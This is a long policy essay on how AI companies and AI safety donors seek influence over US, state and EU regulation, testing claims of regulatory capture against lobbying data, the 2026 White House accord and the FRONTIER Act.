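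Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count that POGO cites. Few congressional offices can have a specialist able to assess them all, but many lobbyists, including some who don't work for AI developers, will offer to help. Public Citizen found that software and services companies accounted for 30 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, with the rest spread over industries such as health care, finance and the media.

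*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control over information. Seven thought officials deferred to companies because of the companies' status. These counts don't measure how much each channel changed policy. The interviews also predate the large super PACs, so the same experts might give election money more weight today.

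Since then, OpenAI has offered Congress something close to a finished law. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The White House had just issued an executive order on advanced AI, and two House members had a draft bill. The blueprint proposed turning recent and pending state laws into federal ones. Writing it must have cost OpenAI far less than a super PAC, and a busy congressional office could copy from it for free.

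The executive branch relies on the companies even more directly. The June order set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Officials can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. In August the White House went over its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. Smaller developers objected, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A company that has seen the framework can start preparing for it before competitors that haven't, so access was valuable here even if the companies didn't change the framework at all.

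Companies also hire people who know the government. In early 2026 Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, its president and vice chairman, and Anthropic put Chris Liddell, a former deputy chief of staff in the same White House, on its board. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. Sriram Krishnan moved in the other direction, joining the White House as an AI adviser from Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later helped fund Leading the Future. Nobody has done an AI version of the study of senators' former aides, so we don't know what these connections are worth.

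Some access comes through advisory meetings. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 technology companies joined the energy secretary and the president's science adviser at a December 2025 roundtable on using AI in government science. Companies that sell AI to laboratories were helping to plan a programme that would buy it, though the officials could hardly have planned it without asking what the products can do.

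### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump held a lunch for technology executives at the White House. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the name that Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

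- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including the risk that it helps with cyber, biological or chemical attacks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes that it sets no consequences for breaking it. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

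*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, during a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, says Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft round before the lunch. Huang gathered support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign.

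Meta's lobbying budget of $5.9 million for that quarter can't explain why Zuckerberg sat beside the Speaker at a state dinner. The head of a small company that spent the same amount would not have been seated there. Zuckerberg was there because he runs one of the largest companies in the world. Meta had also spent money on its relationship with Trump that no lobbying report includes. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts, almost as much as it spent on federal lobbying that year. Nobody can show that the settlement improved Meta's access, but access may cost more than lobbying reports show.

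The accord is weaker evidence of influence than its origins suggest. Trump already opposed new safety rules, so Zuckerberg did not have to persuade him. He gave a willing president a finished text, much as Hall and Deardorff's lobbyist gives an ally a draft bill. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. Those failures put pressure on the White House to act, and the executives had a draft ready. Without it, officials might have written something stricter, or nothing.

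The signatories have since accepted deadlines, which the original text lacked. On December 3 they met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

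Companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was just over half, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. A company with good security that it kept secret would also score zero, so the real record may be better. The new accord has the same weakness, because outsiders can't check compliance with most of its terms.

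A company also can't count on keeping its access. Days after the November elections, in which voters turned against AI, the White House canceled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*).

### Access without results

Huang's dealings with Trump over chip exports show how hard it is to tell what a meeting achieved. In April 2025, NPR reported that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. Within days the government restricted the chip, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion. Huang met Trump again in July, and Nvidia soon announced it would get its export licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

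If the July meeting caused the reversal, it brought a better return than any lobbying campaign in the academic literature. Nvidia spent only about $5 million on federal lobbying that year. But the administration could have made the same decision without Huang, because the United States was also negotiating with China over trade, and some officials thought that selling China slightly outdated chips would keep it dependent on American technology.

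Anthropic had good access too. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and a month later the company offered its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1. It also spent more on lobbying than OpenAI did. Neither its access nor its spending prevented the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, after which Anthropic took its two newest models offline.

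Axios reports that Anthropic's lobbyists also met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department that quarter, and members of both chambers of Congress. Anthropic would rank among the best-connected companies in Washington by number of meetings, but a company in a dispute with the government has to ask for more of them. The count is therefore weak evidence of influence unless we know who asked for the meetings and why.

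Public praise is another cheap way to stay on good terms with a president. The White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025) collects executives' compliments from a September 2025 dinner, where Altman thanked Trump for being "pro-business" and "pro-innovation". Every rival can offer the same praise, so it probably gives no company much of an advantage.

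### The safety side's insiders

AI safety donors have come even closer to Hall and Deardorff's model by funding free staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology fellows who work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows, Politico reported in October 2023. A super PAC could spend that much on advertising in a single House race.

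Critics told Politico that the programme would steer Congress towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's links with OpenAI and Anthropic, which might benefit from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Horizon replied that it does not pursue particular policies and that fellows work for their host offices. Both could be right, because even a fellow who follows every instruction decides which experts to call and which risks to put first in a memo.

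The industry has funded fellows too. Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund six AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Calling one group of fellows expertise and the other influence because of who paid would be inconsistent. A better test would compare the bills, hearings and amendments of offices that got a fellow with those of similar offices that applied but did not get one. No such study seems to exist.

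Advocates can also get meetings without any money for campaigns. ControlAI, a British group that warns of extinction from AI, got many of the meetings described in its *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) by emailing members of Parliament. By the end of 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. But signing a statement is easy for a politician, and Britain had still not passed such rules.

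Government testing institutes could reduce officials' dependence on companies and advocates. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023, and staffed them partly with people from AI companies and the safety field. In 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at the US institute's parent agency objected to the expected appointment of the safety researcher Paul Christiano, because they thought his ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of AI safety, would compromise the agency's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him anyway. Christiano had helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots to follow instructions, and most people who know the subject that well have ties to the companies or to safety donors.

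The institutes have also depended on companies for access to models. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had not let the British institute test models before release, despite promising to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute that August, but these too were voluntary.

### Can expertise be told apart from influence?

Officials would write worse rules if they refused to listen to companies. If OpenAI tells a Senate office that a proposed threshold would cover 30 models instead of the intended three, OpenAI may be right, and if so, the office should change the number even though OpenAI benefits.

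Advice can be true and still mislead, because a company that knows ten relevant facts may mention only the five that favour it. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition can solve this problem. An official can learn the truth without trusting either side if another party knows the missing facts, can prove them and gains from revealing them.

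This should work reasonably well when AI companies disagree. In the dispute over open-weight models, Nvidia has a strong reason to point out weaknesses in the case for restrictions, and sellers of closed models have reason to point out the dangers of open ones. It works badly when all the developers want the same thing. None of them gains by telling Congress that the whole industry's internal safeguards are weak, and outsiders rarely have the evidence to show it.

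A company's support for stricter rules can be self-interested even when those rules would hurt it, because a rule that costs a large developer $1 million may put a small competitor out of business. The tighter chip export controls Anthropic has called for would reduce Nvidia's sales and handicap Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Anthropic may still be right about the security risk, but its recommendation doesn't prove good faith.

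Officials therefore need someone who can examine the models and has no stake in what they find. The outside auditors in the White House accord only partly fit that description, because each company hires its auditor, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. An auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient, and officials may never see the findings.

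## Will AI companies capture their regulators?

AI companies will probably find it easier to capture the technical rules and enforcement of AI laws than to stop the laws from passing. Since 2025 they have repeatedly failed to get Congress to block state AI laws, even as their budgets have grown. They have done better on details, such as the size of fines and which developers must hire an outside inspector, though not all of these gains count as capture.

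### A test for capture

People often call a regulator captured simply because a company got what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should provide:

- an account of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry meant to bring about the change, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

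A company has not captured its regulator if it wins an argument because it is right, or if the government already agreed with it. Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord, for example, but Trump opposed binding safety rules before he saw the draft.

Few accusations meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the industry's federal regulator. He wrote that the regulator "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while supervising them almost entirely in name only. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, shows only what one interested lawyer expected. They think the board that once controlled entry into the US airline business comes closest to meeting their test, but even there they find little proof that the airlines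 caused the policy.

The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one could define it by the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for judging whether an agency enforces a law properly, but not for judging the law itself, since a statute drafted by company lawyers would then count as the public interest.

Capture also varies in degree. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $1 billion of harm and cost $200 million, for a net benefit of $800 million. If lobbying weakens the rule so that it prevents $500 million of harm and costs $150 million, the net benefit falls to $350 million, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If the weakened rule prevents only $100 million of harm and still costs $150 million, the public would be better off without it, which they call strong capture.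 They suspect that weak capture is common and that observers diagnose strong capture far too often.

Industries can gain from more regulation or from less. Older theories of capture were mostly about companies that use rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens the rules or their enforcement. Critics accuse AI companies of both kinds of capture.

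### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for low political spending make different predictions about what will happen as AI companies have more at stake and spend more.

| Explanation | Prediction if stakes and budgets grow | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Weak returns | Little capture, even with much more money | Votes on laws that the public follows |
| Free riding | More favours for single companies than for the whole industry | Exemptions and thresholds that suit one company |
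| Legal limits | More money in channels without limits, and little change in policy | Super PACs, parties and nonprofits |
| Threats | Quiet inaction | Bills that legislators drop or never introduce |
| Cheap access | Capture in technical rules and enforcement that voters do not watch | Definitions, audit standards and penalties |

Inaction is the hardest form of capture to test for. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, as we would expect if legislators feared the super PACs, but it fails to pass most bills on most subjects. Members have also kept introducing AI bills, so they are not too afraid to sponsor one.

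The next table lists the main fights since 2024. Spending on a single fight is almost never public, so most of the figures cover lobbying on every subject.

| Fight | What companies wanted | Known spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | No law | Unknown | Governor vetoed it |
| Moratorium in Congress (2025) | Ten-year ban on state AI rules | About $38 million in six months, all subjects | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
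| Executive order (December 2025) | An end to state rules without a vote in Congress | Unknown | Lawsuits and threats to withhold funds |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A light law that could fit with federal rules | Unknown | A transparency law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | No law, or one like California's | $8.2 million, later, against its sponsor | A law with weaker duties and lower fines |
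| Federal bills (2026) | One national standard | $41.8 million in six months, all subjects | No law yet |
| EU AI Act (2025–26) | Two-year pause | €151 million a year, all digital policy | 16-month delay for many uses |

The $38 million covers the 11 technology companies that Issue One tracks and their trade associations. It comes from their 2026 figure, which was 10 percent higher than a year earlier.

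### The attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it. Tate (2025) reports that senators tried to save it by shortening it to five years and applying it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

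This is a good example of attempted capture, because the companies acted deliberately and the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The vote also fits the theory that political spending has weak returns on issues that voters follow. Opponents ranged from the Teamsters union to the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

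The AI companies also lost the moratorium partly because a rival industry, music, had a powerful ally in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove it, represents Tennessee, the home of Nashville's music business. Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill* explains that she worried the moratorium would block the state's Elvis Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. If the music industry persuaded legislators to protect singers in ways that did too much harm to everyone else, that would be capture too.

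Republican lawmakers tried again that autumn to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and failed again. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. The order therefore gave the companies part of what the Senate had refused them.

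Carpenter and Moss describe a similar episode in banking. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal regulators ruled that some state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Many people now cite those rulings among the causes of the subprime lending crisis. In both cases the industry did better with executive branch officials than it probably would have in Congress.

Still, it is hard to show that AI companies caused the executive order. Trump and his advisers wanted to block state AI laws anyway, and so did conservative groups that don't sell AI. In January 2026 a coalition organised by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity asked Congress to block certain state laws temporarily (*AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026).

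An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and this one has had mixed results. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Musk was giving hundreds of millions of dollars to help Republicans at about the same time, which looks suspicious. The department might have backed xAI anyway, because Trump had told it eight months earlier to challenge state AI laws.

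Despite the support, a judge refused xAI's early request to suspend Minnesota's law, mostly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems in July 2026, after the state had repealed it. The threat of federal action may have contributed to the repeal, but the governor who signed the law in 2024 had asked legislators from the start to revise it.

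### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

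Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers, so that objection can't have been decisive. This makes it more plausible that industry pressure mattered. But some prominent academics and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed SB 1047, and Newsom could have made the same choice without any lobbying if he wanted a less costly law.

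SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its rules on liability for disasters. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta made a supportive statement. OpenAI praised the law as a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Matsui 2025, *Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order*). The companies had fought SB 1047, which could have cost them a lot, but they welcomed SB 53, which required little more than the largest developers were already doing.

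New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to drop that ban, reduce the fines and bring much of the text into line with California's law. New York's law still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

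Both states passed laws that much of the industry had fought, and both laws ended up much weaker than the first proposals. We would expect roughly this if money has little effect on whether a popular law passes but companies have good access to the people who settle its details. It also looks like ordinary bargaining. To call it capture, we would need to know that the dropped provisions would have done the public more good than harm, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

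### The federal bills of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents, and submit to audits.

They would also have had to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private inspector that judges whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Trahan's office explained in its *Great American AI Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards. State attorneys general could still help enforce them.

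OpenAI had proposed something similar in its blueprint that month. The companies wanted a single national standard, but the draft came with federal duties and an expiry date, so it gave them less than the 2025 moratorium would have.

Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

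In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding their own duties only on transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying (*FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

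But one important duty would apply to fewer companies. The June version would have required an independent verification organisation for every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The July version would require one only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. The change, made within seven weeks and without any public vote, would exempt a company with $2 billion in revenue.

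The change may have been sensible, because the largest developers probably pose the most risk. The bill also extended the audit requirement to some companies with as little as $50 million in revenue if they spend at least $1 billion on AI. Outsiders can't tell whether the higher threshold came from a company's lobbyist or from a staff member worried about overloading a new inspection system.

Another clause shows how a company's interest can coincide with a reasonable public one. It would make the suspension power the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. AI companies had good reason to want this after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June. The clause would also replace improvised orders with written findings, hearings and court review, which many people with no stake in AI would support.

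By September, the conditions attached to a national standard had become stricter again. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Over about 14 months, companies had gone from seeking a moratorium with no federal duties to facing drafts that could keep their products off the market, even though they spent more on politics over that period.

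### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Many of its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying these rules until as late as December 2027. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on that date in May 2026, which gave the companies 16 of the 24 months they had asked for.

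The companies clearly intended this result, but there was also a practical reason for the delay. The Act relies on technical standards that explain how to comply, and the committees writing them were far behind schedule. Without the delay, a hospital or bank might have had to obey the rules before those standards were finished. US officials were also pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules, so European companies were not solely responsible for the delay.

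The standards are a better place to look for capture than the timetable. Company employees and consultants hold many of the seats on the committees that write them, partly because the work takes years and few public interest groups can pay someone to do it. The committees' decisions are too technical to attract much attention, yet they largely determine what the Act will mean in practice.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, but the rules it accompanies still took effect on schedule in August 2025. The largest AI developers therefore got less relief than the many ordinary companies that use AI.

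### Are safety rules themselves a form of capture?

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that large AI companies want safety rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know little about AI will seek advice from dominant companies, which have their own interests. Rules written with their help may protect the companies much more than the public.

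The theory is plausible for some kinds of rules. Suppose each new model needs $20 million of testing before a government will approve it. That is a trivial cost for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it would rule out a start-up with $30 million in the bank. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out how governments could approve frontier models before release, treats this as a serious problem. Even without lobbying, approval systems tend to favour older and larger producers, whose applications often move faster and need less evidence.

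Rules that assume developers keep control of their models also help OpenAI and Anthropic against open-weight competitors, even if nobody designed the rules for that purpose. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor users and switch the model off. But once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't comply with an order to withdraw it.

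The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Complying with the current state laws also costs too little to keep many competitors out. The highest estimate for the RAISE Act was $6.8 million over ten years. At that estimate, a developer that just reached the law's $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 0.14 percent of its revenue on compliance.

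Stricter rules for large companies can help small ones. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models a market in which the public scrutinises a dominant AI company more closely than a newcomer. The dominant company has to give up some performance to make its model safer. The newcomer can focus more on performance, so it needs less data to compete. But its model is less safe, and competition may lead companies to keep lowering their safety standards. An exemption for small developers therefore weakens the accusation of capture but also reduces safety somewhat, especially if a small developer can build a dangerous model.

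The companies' positions are evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory. If strict rules protected large developers from competition, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have supported SB 1047, but they opposed it. They accepted SB 53 after it became law. OpenAI and Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the Massachusetts proposal for frequent independent evaluations. Large companies seem to prefer rules that are cheap to comply with over strict ones, and such rules do little to keep out competitors.

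Anthropic fits the theory better because it has supported several rules that its larger rivals opposed, though that alone doesn't reveal its motives. A better test would be whether it supports a proposal that protects the public but costs Anthropic more than its competitors.

Policies defended as help for small companies can also benefit large ones. A California law, AB 2013, makes AI developers of every size publish summaries of their training data. The June draft would have overridden that law, which Trahan's office defended by citing the burden on start-ups and open-source developers. But the override would have freed OpenAI and Google from the law too. Congress could have exempted only small developers.

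Carpenter and Moss would not accept a company's benefit as proof of capture in any of these cases. They criticise an economist who argued that large textile companies stopped opposing limits on cotton dust because the cost of complying kept out newcomers. The companies might have stopped because they had already paid for the equipment they needed to comply. Similarly, a large AI developer that already publishes safety plans has little reason to fight a law that requires them.

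*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI companies may not be the only groups that try to influence a central AI regulator, because AI threatens many existing interests. For example, a professional association could demand safety tests for AI legal or medical advice mainly to protect its members' incomes. Regulators would then need protection from AI's opponents as well as from AI companies.

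### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and many of them want stricter AI laws. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) predicts many bills on AI systems and data centres. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act (Targeted News Service, 2026). House plans from November would let states keep stronger laws, so companies would lose much of what they wanted from a federal law.

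The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, and thinks Trump might sign it.

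In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees Trump's veto power as a reason for Democrats to settle for light rules. The veto also makes access to the president more valuable, because companies that can't win a majority in Congress need to persuade only him. But if Trump vetoed a bill he already disliked, that would not show capture.

The stakes seem to have risen. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Investors expected limits on data centres as well as AI safety rules, so much of the fall probably had nothing to do with the safety rules. But if fear of the safety rules caused only 1 percent of it, avoiding them would be worth $25 billion to shareholders, about 75 times the visible spending on AI policy in 2026. We should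 expect companies to spend more in 2027.

The extra money is more likely to matter after an AI law passes, when officials have to turn its general duties into detailed rules. It probably won't defeat a popular AI law in Congress while voters are paying attention. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in response to other groups. Businesses may sometimes have had better arguments, but the pattern fits the access explanation.

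The July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave many decisions to officials, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and rules for licensing inspectors. The plans would have to draw on widely accepted industry practices, so whatever companies already do could become the legal standard. Officials could raise the size thresholds by rule, which would exempt more developers, but the bill's summary mentions no power to lower them.

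Developers would also choose and pay their own inspectors, which would give the inspectors the same conflict of interest as the auditors in the White House accord. The bill includes some protection. The government would license the inspectors, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on their independence. An inspector would also have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

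If Congress passes a law like this, several developments would be signs of capture:

- Officials raise a threshold after a company just above it complains, without evidence that companies of that size are safe.
- The minimum requirements match the companies' existing practices, even where the government's own experts recommended more.
- Developers leave strict inspectors for lenient ones, and the government keeps licensing the lenient ones.
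- Serious incidents become more common, but officials almost never impose a fine.

Any of these could have an innocent explanation. Few fines, for example, could mean that companies are obeying the law. Internal emails and meeting records would help show whether companies caused the decisions, and Democrats will soon have the power to subpoena those documents.

State enforcement would be a useful comparison. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could receive the same reports as federal officials and enforce many of the same duties. If several states won cases over conduct that federal officials had seen and ignored, it would be much harder to argue that those officials had found nothing wrong.

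## Does funding AI safety advocacy pay off?

Some AI safety advocacy probably pays off, but low political spending is poor evidence for this. The case is stronger for cheap, specific work, such as helping a legislator draft a bill or defending an existing law, than for expensive election campaigns, where it is weakest. Nobody has directly measured the return on AI safety advocacy, so any estimate has to combine research on other kinds of lobbying with a few recent cases.

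### The argument from cheap influence

The Tullock paradox, that political influence seems to cost far less than it is worth, appeals to donors because it would make advocacy a bargain. By the usual figures, sugar growers got more than $14,000 for every dollar they contributed. If donors could get good laws passed for anything close to that price, few charities could do as much good per dollar.

Suppose a $10 million campaign raises the chance of a law by one percentage point, and the law would be worth $5 billion to the public. The expected benefit is $50 million, a return of 5 to 1. But if opponents respond and cancel four-fifths of the effect, the chance rises by 0.2 points, the expected benefit falls to $10 million, and the campaign just breaks even.

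The law might also be a mistake. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it would cost the public $5 billion instead of providing $5 billion in benefits, its expected value falls to $4 billion. The $10 million campaign then has an expected return of only $8 million, and the donor should have kept the money or funded something else.

A donor can't judge which of these numbers to believe from how little companies spend. Companies may spend little because a small amount is enough to get what they want, or because no amount they could afford would help. Only the first explanation would suggest that a donor's money could also have an effect, and even then companies may already have made the gains that cost little.

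One percentage point may also be too high. Kang's estimates for energy policy, applied to a law worth $5 billion, imply that a supporter who spends $66,000 gets $850,000 in expected benefit, a return of about 13 to 1, while one who spends $3 million gets only $2.5 million. If AI policy works the same way, hiring a first lobbyist is an excellent investment, but funding a $10 million campaign is a bad one.

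### How opponents respond

The idea that lobbying provokes more lobbying comes from David Austen-Smith and John Wright's *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994), which tried to explain why groups lobby legislators who already agree with them. They argued that a group has no reason to visit a senator who supports its position until opponents start lobbying her, and then it has to answer them. They found support for this in the lobbying over Robert Bork's Supreme Court nomination, which the Senate rejected in 1987. Hall and Deardorff instead explain such visits as help for allies who are short of staff, and both explanations could be true.

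The contest model roughly estimates how much a response might cancel. In the earlier example, a company with $10 billion at stake faces resistance equivalent to $100 million of spending, and its best budget is $900 million. Now suppose safety donors add $10 million to the resistance.

| | Resistance | Company's spending | Chance that the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | $100 million | $900 million | 10.0% |
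| After it, if the company does nothing | $110 million | $900 million | 10.9% |
| After it, if the company responds | $110 million | $939 million | 10.5% |

The company spends another $39 million, almost four times what the donors spent, but cancels only 45 percent of the campaign's effect. In this model, the company's best response never cancels more than half of the effect, because the company stops spending when another dollar would bring back less than a dollar. If the law is worth $5 billion to the public, each dollar the donors spend still produces about $2.40 in public benefit.

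A loss of four-fifths is therefore pessimistic for a fight that is already under way, but more realistic when a campaign provokes an opponent who had been ignoring the issue. Most bills attract no lobbying at all, so a donor who starts lobbying on one of them risks creating an opponent. This is less of a worry for federal AI law than for an obscure rule on, say, laboratory equipment, because AI companies were already lobbying before the safety super PACs existed.

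### What the research on lobbying implies

In 2020, Matt Lerner reviewed the research on lobbying Congress to find out whether altruistic donors could use lobbying too. He stated how confident he was in each conclusion.

| Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Direct lobbying can change policy | 85% |
| In general, richer groups are no more or less likely to win than their poorer opponents | 80% |
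| A dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for it | 70% |
| Lobbying works better on issues the public doesn't notice | 65%, later withdrawn |
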